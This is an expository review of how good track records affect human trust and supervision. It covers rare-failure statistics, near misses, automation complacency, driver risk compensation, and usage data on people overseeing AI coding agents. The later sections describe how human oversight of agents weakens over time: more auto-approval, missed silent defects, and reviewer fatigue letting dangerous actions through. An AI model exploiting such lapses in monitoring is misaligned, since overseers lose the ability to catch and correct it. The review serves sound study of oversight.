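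Five of the good systems fail during their pilots by bad luck. If companies drop them, nobody finds out that they were good. The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March called this pattern the "hot stove effect" in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones as well. People stop trying something that went badly, so they get no more evidence that could correct a bad first impression, whereas they continue with something that went well and gradually learn if their first impression was too good.

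The effect therefore supports two of the rival accounts of what follows a pilot. Companies underuse good systems that had unlucky starts, and the systems they do expand have records that make them look better than they are. Further use corrects this second error with little harm when failures are frequent and minor, but if the failure is rare and severe, a company may not discover the error until an accident happens.

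Updates also weaken a record, because the old results are evidence about a different system. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much new testing an update requires after 69 million clean miles with the old version. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no new miles. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million, far more than the old version needed. The original 90% confidence in the old version carries over only as far as the assessor trusts the update. The same figures apply to an unchanged car that moves to a new city.

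Most updates presumably improve a system, in which case the old record makes the new version look worse than it is. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that a good repair can at most remove the fault, while a bad one can reduce reliability by any amount. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that every software version needs some road testing of its own.

### When a few failures cause most of the harm

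The rule of three bounds how often a system fails, not how much harm a failure does. Harm is heavy-tailed when very large losses are rare but not rare enough to stop them from making up much of the total. Suppose a system can fail in three ways:

| Loss from one failure | Frequency | Average cost per task | Chance of at least one in 1,000 tasks | Chance of at least one in 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
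| $100 | 1 in 100 tasks | $1 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| $10,000 | 1 in 10,000 tasks | $1 | 10% | almost 100% |
| $1 million | 1 in 1 million tasks | $1 | 0.1% | 10% |

The true average cost is $3 a task. About nine pilots in ten will contain only the $100 failures, so those companies will measure an average cost of about $1. After 100,000 tasks, nine companies in ten will still have had no million-dollar failure and will measure about $2. The tenth will measure $12 or more. Most companies that expand will therefore have a long and accurate record that understates the average cost, and they won't be able to tell this from the record.

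Mathematicians often describe such losses with a power law, in which the probability that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest loss. If α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite, and the average of the recorded losses tends to keep rising as the record gets longer. Real losses have a ceiling, such as the balance of the account an agent can access, but the average then depends on that ceiling, which can't be estimated from a clean record.

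Some systems' worst errors do little more harm than their typical ones, and for these systems a pilot will give a good estimate of the average harm. For AI agents, the distribution of harm is largely unknown because there is little systematic data on the severity of the harm they cause.

### What frequent failures and near misses add

People who trust a system after a clean pilot are right that frequent failures are unlikely. A system that fails once in 100 tasks would get through 1,000 without a failure only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a clean pilot of 1,000 tasks practically rules out that failure rate. If most of the harm in a deployment comes from common, minor errors, a modest pilot is enough to justify expansion. Kalra and Paddock found that deaths are too rare for test driving to show that a self-driving car's death rate is acceptable, but that a few million miles with a good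 record could show that its crash and injury rates are. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* now reports such a result for one company.

Tracking near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not, may help a company put a bound on the rate of rarer failures. The safety researcher Heinrich proposed that 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries occur for every major injury. If that ratio held for an AI system, 1,000 tasks without a near miss would put the upper bound on the rate of major accidents at 1 in 100,000 tasks. A company that tracked only major accidents would need 300,000 tasks without one to get the same bound.

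The inference is reliable only if the ratio is accurate. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care, notes that people call Heinrich's ratio a law although it was only an estimate. Near misses may also reveal less about severe failures in software than in physical systems. A bridge under too much load may crack before it collapses, but Littlewood and Strigini observe that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so a severe failure may occur without milder ones first. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

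A falling number of warning signs can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues reject safety claims that simply extrapolate the trend in disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over from the car. Fewer disengagements may mean that the car has improved or that drivers have become complacent about the automation.

The records must also distinguish between kinds of failure. A car's safety monitor can brake when there is no danger or fail to brake when there is, and many logs would record either one simply as a failure. Salako and Muhammad show that even an assessor who tries to read such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

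## Experiments on people who rely on a system that rarely fails

A system that has completed 1,000 tasks without failing could still have a failure rate of 3 in 1,000, but few users will do that calculation, and they go by what they have seen instead. Psychologists have studied how people judge rare events from experience and how well they monitor a machine that usually works.

### Learning the odds from experience

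A parent who looks up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough may read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. Few doctors have seen such a case. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) suggested that doctors and parents might disagree about vaccination partly because they learned about the risk in different ways.

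They tested the idea on 100 students in Israel. There were six choices, each between two options, and each student faced three of them. Half of the students read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each option, and each click showed a random result from that button's option. They could click as often as they liked before choosing an option to play for real money.

| Choice | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
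|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4, or 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |

The second row most resembles the decision whether to keep checking an automated system, because the choice is between a small certain loss and a small chance of a large one. The gamble was slightly worse on average, yet twice as many students took it after sampling as after reading the odds. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if the samplers gave rare events too little weight.

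The samplers stopped after a median of 15 clicks, or about seven per button. As a result, 78% saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true probability. When that outcome was bad, 92% of those who had seen it less often than expected chose the option that could produce it, compared with 50% of those who had seen it at least as often as expected.

When failures are rare, small samples give the right failure rate on average, but most people will see a rate that is too low. Suppose 100 people each give 200 tasks to an agent that fails on one task in 1,000. About 82 of them will see no failures and may think the agent safer than it is. The other 18 will see a failure rate at least five times the true one and may think the agent more dangerous than it is.

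Researchers disagree about whether this is the whole explanation. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the students' choices. Prospect theory, the standard account of how people choose when they know the odds, holds that they give small probabilities too much weight. Most of the samplers' choices contradicted the theory when Fox and Hadar used the true odds, but most agreed with it when they used the frequencies each student had seen. They then repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the odds, and the estimates closely matched the frequencies seen (median correlation 0.97). Fox and Hadar concluded that sampling error explained almost the whole effect, though the theory still matched only 63% of choices when they used the students' own estimates.

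Barron and Ursino (2013) argued in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that sampling error does not fully explain why people underweight rare events. The largest review, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap between choices based on descriptions and choices based on experience, but a gap remained when sampling error was close to zero. Recent outcomes had extra influence only when participants chose when to stop sampling, as companies often do with a pilot.

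In another experiment, people are told the odds and then choose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They tend to prefer the certain loss at first, but come to favour the gamble after fewer than five rounds with feedback. The two options have the same average loss, so switching isn't a mistake. But the change is hard to explain as rational updating unless people doubt the stated odds. It suggests that telling users a system's true failure rate may not be enough to keep them checking.

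### Lucky escapes

People who count near misses as successes will misjudge the risk even when they have seen plenty of warning signs. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people count them this way in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. Participants rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed clearly from that of the manager whose mission failed. NASA employees and contractors showed the same pattern as students.

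The next experiments were about how people act after a near miss. In one, Dillon and Tinsley had participants plan the daily operations of a vehicle whose wheels could be damaged. Everyone saw data on failures, but only one group received an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. Across these experiments, people told about near misses chose the riskier option more often and perceived less risk.

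Surviving a hazard is some evidence that a system can withstand it, so a rational person might become slightly less worried. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation but concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Those people would correctly say how likely a failure was if asked, and still take the extra risk.

How people respond to a near miss seems to depend on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but the effect can reverse when they see it as one that almost happened. People could interpret a log entry such as "agent deleted the wrong folder, restored from backup" either way.

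### Watching a machine that usually works

The standard experiment on automation complacency used a simple flight simulator. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel levels, while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults. When the software missed a fault, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes one version with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For half of the participants, the software caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the other half, the number alternated between 14 and 9. All the participants knew that the software was not completely reliable.

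The two groups began at about the same level. By the fifth block, people with variable software were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those with constant software were catching far fewer. When the software stopped working altogether in the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people. The gap in monitoring performance between constant and variable reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. But when monitoring was the only task, people did it very well whatever the software's reliability. So they could watch the gauges, but when they had other tasks, they gave their attention to those instead.

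Monitoring less closely could be a sensible choice, because the experimenters had told participants to focus on the two manual tasks and a missed fault corrected itself after ten seconds. But the variable group monitored much better without doing significantly worse at the manual tasks, so better monitoring seems to have interfered little with them.

The experiment supports the general claim about good track records less clearly than writers often assume. In the 1992 version, people monitored software that missed 7 of 16 faults about as poorly as software that missed 2. Their complacency came from the software's consistency rather than from a good record. The experiment covered a narrow range of reliability, though, and both systems failed far more often than any product a company would leave unattended. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) studied more reliable systems in *Automation-induced complacency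 for monitoring highly reliable systems* and found that people monitored less well as reliability rose.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" explains why this problem is hard to solve through design. Designers automate a job because they consider human operators unreliable, but leave operators the tasks they cannot automate. Operators must also monitor the machine, although people are poor at watching for rare events. When such an event occurs, operators have to take over when they are out of practice and often don't know what the machine has been doing.

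Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely intervene. Companies have an incentive to invest less, since training looks wasteful when a system seldom needs help. For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding deliberate points of friction, rotating human supervisors, and giving them practice to preserve their skills. They also warn that developers can train models on users' responses, so careless approvals may shape later agents.

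*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, gives the argument some quantitative support. It compared systems that did more of a task with systems that did less. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people with more of it performed worse, and they understood less of what was going on. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder.

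The trade-off can still be worth making. If more automation saves $2 on every task but adds $5,000 to the cost of each failure, it saves money overall as long as the system fails less than once in 2,500 tasks. A company may therefore be right to expand automation as its system improves, even if each failure does more harm, provided it has a good estimate of the failure rate.

The meta-analysis compares degrees of automation rather than good and bad track records, so it provides evidence about what happens after someone gives a system more autonomy, but not about why they did so.

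### When people see a system err

Other experiments have found that people trust systems too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and to choose between their own judgement and a statistical model. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They forgave a person's mistakes more readily than the model's.

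Later work shows that this aversion depends on the circumstances. The same three researchers found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, gave people advice without first showing them the adviser's errors. People generally followed the same advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, but experienced forecasters did not.

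Aversion and complacency are compatible because people in the experiments saw different kinds of failure. A forecasting model is visibly wrong almost every time, if only by a little. Users have few reasons to reject a system that rarely fails or whose failures are hard to see. Companies would therefore probably abandon good systems mainly when errors are frequent and obvious, and trust bad ones too much when errors are rare or hidden. The experiments also measured different decisions. Dietvorst and colleagues measured whether people chose to use a model at all, while Parasuraman and colleagues measured how closely people watched software they could not turn off.

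### Supervising coding agents

In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed many of an AI agent's hidden errors. Each participant completed six tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two, code that failed the supplied tests in another two, and code that passed the tests but contained a defect in the last two. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 silent defects, although the researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

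Lack of effort explains few of the misses. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could have revealed the defect. In one task, for example, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not show this, but charging a customer and refunding the same amount would, because the balance should then be zero and would not be. In five cases, participants had evidence that could have revealed the defect but did not understand what it meant.

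Beginner Python programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced ones fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents did not help people fix more defects, which is some evidence against the idea that people learn to supervise agents simply by using them.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had actually performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though their confidence in their solutions hardly changed between the rounds. Practice may explain part of the increase. By contrast, extra scrutiny seemed to fade quickly after the agent had visibly failed a test. This may be because people still trust tests after seeing the agent fail one, whereas learning about a hidden defect shows them that code can pass and still be wrong. If so, companies would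 gain more from auditing a sample of apparently successful work than from waiting for visible failures.

This agent's code was defective in four of six tasks, so it was not a system that rarely fails, and the researchers did not compare agents with different track records. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether earlier successes caused people to overlook defects. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers comes closer to testing this, because a series of harmless requests came before the dangerous one, but either tiredness or trust could explain the testers' declining catch rate.

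*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who checks an agent's actions perfectly up to a limit, then tires and becomes less reliable with each further request. With a limit of 25 reviews, sending the reviewer every action lets through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions lets through 42%. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer tires and notes that the result follows directly from that assumption. The simulation shows how more review could make an agent less safe, but doesn't test whether this happens with real people.

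### Professionals and organisations

Most of the people in these experiments were students or other volunteers with little at stake. One participant in the coding study said the tasks felt unimportant, so there was no need to put in as much effort. Professionals have training and a reputation to protect, and their mistakes have consequences. But they also watch the same system for years, which a two-hour experiment cannot reproduce.

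The best-known test with professionals contradicts the meta-analysis. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had expert operators carry out realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. They did not find the pattern in which more automation helps in routine work but hurts when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulation and its measures were not suited to detecting the effect. However, they had few studies of real operators to cite in response, because hardly any existed when they did their meta-analysis.

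In a later exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning went further and doubted that laboratory data can predict performance in a complex workplace, arguing that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. If they are right, the size of an effect in a desktop flight simulator is a poor guide to its size in a control room or a software company. Evidence on drivers is also mixed. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some earlier studies found that partial automation disturbs drivers' mental workload, while others found little difference from manual driving.

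NASA's staff judged near misses much as students did, so expertise does not always keep people from misjudging them. But rating an imaginary manager is much easier than running a space programme, where engineers can object and managers have to answer for a disaster.

The experiments also leave out most of the decisions organisations make. Participants could watch a system less closely or take a risk with a vehicle, but they could not give an agent 50 times as many tasks or access to a company's accounts. The people who make such decisions in a company often don't supervise the system themselves and may see only a summary of its results.

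An organisation can also correct some individual errors by pooling its employees' experience. Suppose 100 employees each give 200 tasks to an agent that fails once in 2,000. About 90 of them will never experience a failure, but together they will have about ten, enough to roughly estimate the failure rate if they notice and report them. If they notice only 40%, roughly the share of silent defects that participants fixed in the coding study, the organisation will count four and estimate the rate at 1 in 5,000.

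## Field studies of drivers and others who were made safer

Road-safety researchers have been measuring risk compensation outside the laboratory for half a century. To calculate an offset, they need two numbers. One is the safety gain that a device would bring if nobody changed their behaviour, which usually comes from engineers. The other is the gain that actually followed:

offset = 1 − (actual gain ÷ expected gain)

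This calculation attributes the whole difference between the two gains to drivers' behaviour, so if the engineers were too optimistic, drivers will appear to have become reckless.

### Safety rules and seat-belt laws

Peltzman's 1975 study put the offset at about 100%. He estimated how US road deaths had varied with alcohol, speed, income and other factors before the safety rules, used this to project later death rates, and compared the projections with the actual figures up to 1972. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he was most confident of, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". He also found more deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists, and more accidents that damaged only property.

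The main weakness of Peltzman's study is its projection. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructs his equations and finds them too unstable to be useful for prediction. Robertson objected to how Peltzman combined different kinds of road deaths, because if more people take up motorcycling, more motorcyclists will die however car drivers behave. After Robertson allowed for this and removed some doubtful measures, Peltzman's model showed that the rules had reduced deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, used data up to 1981 and added factors such as the weight of cars. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved in cars.

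Seat-belt laws allow a better test because US states passed them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compared belt use and traffic deaths across the country from 1983 to 1997. Belts can affect pedestrian and cyclist deaths only by changing how people drive.

| Method | Change in deaths outside cars when belt use rises by a tenth |
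|---|---|
| Comparing all states and years | +1.6% |
| Comparing each state only with itself over time | −1.2% |
| Using only the changes in belt use that new laws produced | −0.4% (not clearly different from zero) |

The first result looks like risk compensation, and some earlier studies had interpreted it that way. But it could also arise if people are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous. The third method largely avoids this problem if states did not time their laws in response to changes in road deaths. Cohen and Einav found no sign that they had.

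Their estimate is imprecise, ranging from a 2.8% fall in deaths outside cars to a 2% rise. Even a 2% rise would offset only about a fifth of the lives that belts saved inside cars.

Belted drivers could also offset some of their own protection by taking more risks. The government expected 5,536 fewer deaths a year if belt use rose from 68% to 90%, but Cohen and Einav's estimates imply 1,500 to 3,000. If the government's figure was right, drivers offset between 46% and 73% of the benefit. But drivers who took that much more risk would probably have killed more pedestrians too, so the government's estimate may have been too high.

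Cohen and Einav had no data on how many people were walking or cycling. One of their models also showed a rise of about 9% in deaths outside cars in states that let the police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt. When Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) extended the data to 2019 in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, that increase was no longer statistically significant. Most of their other models also found no effect on people outside cars. But when they gave more weight to populous states, three of four models showed more such deaths after states had tightened an existing law.

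### Anti-lock brakes and airbags

The field study closest to a true experiment randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994, *Improved safety through improved technical measures*). The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers also went faster, took corners more sharply and braked hard more often, according to *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006).

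People often cite this study as evidence that riskier driving cancelled out the whole benefit of anti-lock brakes. The observations of driving style show that drivers changed their behaviour, but the accident figures can't show by how much. Analysts had predicted that anti-lock brakes would prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes in Germany. A study would need roughly 1,000 accidents in each group to detect a reduction of that size reliably, so a smaller study could easily find no difference when there was one.

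Other studies of anti-lock brakes show how hard it is to infer behaviour from accident totals. Vrolix describes an analysis by Evans and Gerrish in which cars with these brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead on wet roads, but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less room, even if its own driver takes no extra risk. But because the two effects nearly cancelled out, they could be mistaken for an offset of almost 100%. In Oslo, Sagberg and colleagues measured behaviour directly. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead by 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for other taxis, which is 15 metres closer at 90 kilometres per hour.

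Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State over five years, including drivers who had no accidents. Safety-conscious people were more likely to buy cars with airbags or anti-lock brakes, so the researchers modelled the choice of car and the accidents together. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

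Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Airbags reduced the chance of an evident injury by about 20%, and engineers had expected up to 40%, which implies an offset of 50%. But the margin of error runs from a 69% reduction to a 29% increase, so the data are compatible with no offset and with one far above 100%. The sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. The researchers also had no speed data, so they inferred that trips were faster from the fact that the safety benefit was smaller than expected.

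### Motor racing

Car races avoid many of the things that complicate studies of ordinary traffic. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) points out that in NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, the cars are similar, safety equipment is required and drivers rarely race on wet tracks.

Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found in about two decades of NASCAR data that drivers drove more recklessly as cars became safer. Total injuries still fell, so the offset was below 100%. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a later rule that required drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint. Accidents per race increased, but serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, so the offset for those injuries was small. Spectators and pit crews, who had no new protection, faced more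 danger.

NASCAR brought in softer barriers and stricter rules on seats and belts in the same years as the restraint, according to ABC News' *The New NASCAR*, so Pope and Tollison's result may partly reflect these measures. Racing drivers also have more to gain from a little extra speed than other drivers do. Sobel thought ordinary motorists probably respond the same way, but acknowledged in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that racing drivers are different.

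After several years of safety improvements, NASCAR relaxed its rules on aggressive driving. A spokesman told ABC News that the safety work had made this possible. The organisation itself responded to the extra safety, much as a company might give an AI agent more freedom after a successful trial.

### Do people restore a fixed level of risk?

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim than Peltzman. His theory of risk homeostasis holds that each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behaviour when they perceive more or less risk than that, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. The theory implies that people eventually offset about 100% of a safety device's benefit unless the device also changes their target.

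His supporters usually cite Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped immediately, then returned to their earlier level within about a year. But this could also happen without a fixed target level of risk. Swedes may have driven very carefully at first because they overestimated the danger of the new arrangement, then relaxed as they learned otherwise.

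Long-term trends also count against Wilde's theory. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, report that US road deaths per mile fell by about 3% a year between 1920 and 2010, which adds up to a fall of roughly 94%. This doesn't refute the theory directly, because the theory concerns accidents per hour on the road (ILO Encyclopaedia, 2011). But average speeds would have had to rise about fifteenfold to keep deaths per hour constant.

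Wilde could reply that Americans' target level of risk fell over those 90 years, but he never explained how to measure the target, so he could give the same reply to almost any result. Vrolix reports this objection and adds that the theory is hard to apply to individuals because it is about accident rates in whole populations. She still finds general agreement that road users adapt to some safety measures. Winston and colleagues, however, cite a 1998 paper in which O'Neill and Williams rejected even that, arguing that studies had repeatedly refuted the offset hypothesis.

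### When people compensate

In a lecture published in 2000, the injury-prevention specialist James Hedlund suggested four conditions for risk compensation. People must notice the safety measure, be affected by it, have a motive to behave differently, and be free to do so. Someone who runs an AI agent will often meet all four.

| Condition | A driver with better brakes | Someone whose agent has a good record |
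|---|---|---|
| Notices the change | The car stops sooner | One task after another succeeds |
| Is affected by it | Driving fast feels safer | Reading every request feels unnecessary |
| Has a motive | Arrives earlier | Gets more work done |
| Is free to respond | Police enforce most traffic laws loosely | Can switch on auto-approve |

In Econlib, the economist David Henderson gives an example of the same process in reverse. When his young daughter unfastened her seat belt to fetch a book, he slowed from about 65 or 70 miles per hour to 55 and watched the road more carefully. He knew about the extra danger, cared about it, and could respond at once.

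A company can remove the fourth condition by disabling auto-approve, but its staff can still approve requests without reading them. It may have more success removing the first. Vrolix cites several researchers who found that drivers compensate more for devices that prevent accidents, such as better brakes, than for devices that reduce injuries, such as airbags. Drivers notice improved brakes every day, but they see no effect from an airbag until a crash. By analogy, users would probably check less when an agent makes fewer visible mistakes, but might hardly react to automatic backups running in the background. None of the studies described here tested this, and Hedlund's conditions predict only whether people will compensate, not how much.

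### Drivers who get used to partial automation

Cars that do part of the driving resemble AI agents more closely than seat belts do. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Partial automation also keeps the car in its lane, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

In early studies of adaptive cruise control, problems appeared within a single session. In one simulator experiment that Vrolix describes, four of 12 drivers hit the vehicle ahead when the system failed. In another, drivers reacted too late to a stationary queue that the system could not detect, although the researchers had told them about its limits. On a closed test track, 18 drivers were about a third less likely to respond to the brake lights ahead within a safe time when they used the system.

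Such short sessions can't show what happens as a good record builds up. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology therefore lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month and filmed them driving. Drivers whose cars had partial automation showed little sign of disengagement at first. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely to be disengaged while using it, for instance by looking at a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The cars did not change during the month, so better technology can't explain the difference.

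Maheshri and Winston object that people in studies of this kind may drive differently when they know they are being filmed, and that volunteers may be more careful than most drivers. Both would tend to make the observed disengagement too low. But drivers may also get used to the camera, in which case some of the increase in disengagement over the month would have nothing to do with trust in the car. If getting used to the camera explained the whole increase, their attention should have fallen just as much when they drove manually.

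IIHS later studied 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles over about a month with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. They usually responded quickly to the system's attention reminders, and fewer reminders escalated to stronger warnings as the weeks passed. But they also spent more time on other activities between reminders. They seem to have learned when to expect a reminder and to have given the response it required.

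Whether partial automation causes more crashes is less clear. IIHS reported in 2024 that insurance and crash data for Nissan and BMW cars gave no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes, but also did not show that it made driving more dangerous. Maheshri and Winston cite a 2025 study they wrote with a co-author as credible evidence that even low levels of automated safety technology reduce accidents and deaths. If that technology includes automatic emergency braking, the two findings are easy to reconcile, because emergency braking doesn't take over any of the driver's routine work.

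### A safer system and a better record

Most of these studies measure how people respond to a device that has actually made them safer, whereas a good track record may change only what they believe.

Suppose supervisors go from missing 10% of an agent's failures to missing 20%. If a new version of the agent fails one-fifth as often, expected harm per task still falls by 60%. It would have fallen by 80% if they had checked as carefully as before, so the offset is 25%. But if the agent is unchanged and has just gone a long time without a failure, expected harm per task doubles, and the offset is undefined because there is no safety gain. The supervisors may have seen the same run of successes in both cases.

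For this reason, a small offset for seat belts does not mean that people respond only slightly to a good record. The month-long driving trials are better evidence because the same people used the same system throughout. They show that drivers supervised the system less over time, but they included too few drivers to measure how much harm followed. Some drivers may also have been too wary at the start, and right to relax a little. To find out, researchers would need to compare drivers' crash rates in their first weeks with a system to their crash rates many months later, with the software and the roads unchanged.

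## Usage data from people supervising AI agents

The driving trials kept the cars the same but followed only a few dozen people. Companies that sell AI agents can record millions of sessions, but while they collect this data, they release new models, new users arrive, and people give the agents harder work.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy uses two kinds of records. The company can follow whole sessions in its own product, Claude Code. For products that other companies build on its models, it sees individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message, but can't link them into sessions.

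Claude Code users with about 750 sessions turn on auto-approve about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. More interruptions do not necessarily mean that users catch more errors. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

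An interruption also has to come in time. A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and an agent can delete a folder much faster than that, so interrupting works best for errors that people can undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls were irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Users presumably wanted most of those actions. But if each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action.

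The comparison between new and experienced users may also reflect differences between the people in each group. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than others to use auto-approve from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the increase in auto-approve use may come from people discovering the setting.

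The growth in the longest turns is similarly hard to interpret. Nearly all other turns stayed about as long as before, and the longest became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests they shortened because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

People supervise AI agents less closely on complex tasks. In products from companies other than Anthropic, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The gap may exist because approving every step is less practical in a long task and because complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users. Claude Code partly makes up for the difference by asking for clarification more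 than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

The study's best evidence that trust was justified comes from Anthropic's own staff, who intervened less as the agent succeeded more often, because these data cover task success as well as supervision. But Claude judged whether a task had succeeded, and it may have missed the same hidden defects as the staff.

Anthropic acknowledges that its data come from one provider and mostly from software work, where people can test results before using them. It can't see reviews that customers do elsewhere, or reliably distinguish real work from security tests. It also didn't measure how much harm followed when users gave agents more autonomy.

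### Reviewers who see more of an agent's code

Open-source projects publish their code reviews, so outside researchers can study them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined how people reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents submitted between January and July 2025. Their sample was 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. They compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

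| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval shows a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%, between the first and second halves of each person's reviews. It rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%. The median time between an agent submitting a change and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think the changes were waiting longer in a queue, but they had no record of how long anyone spent reading.

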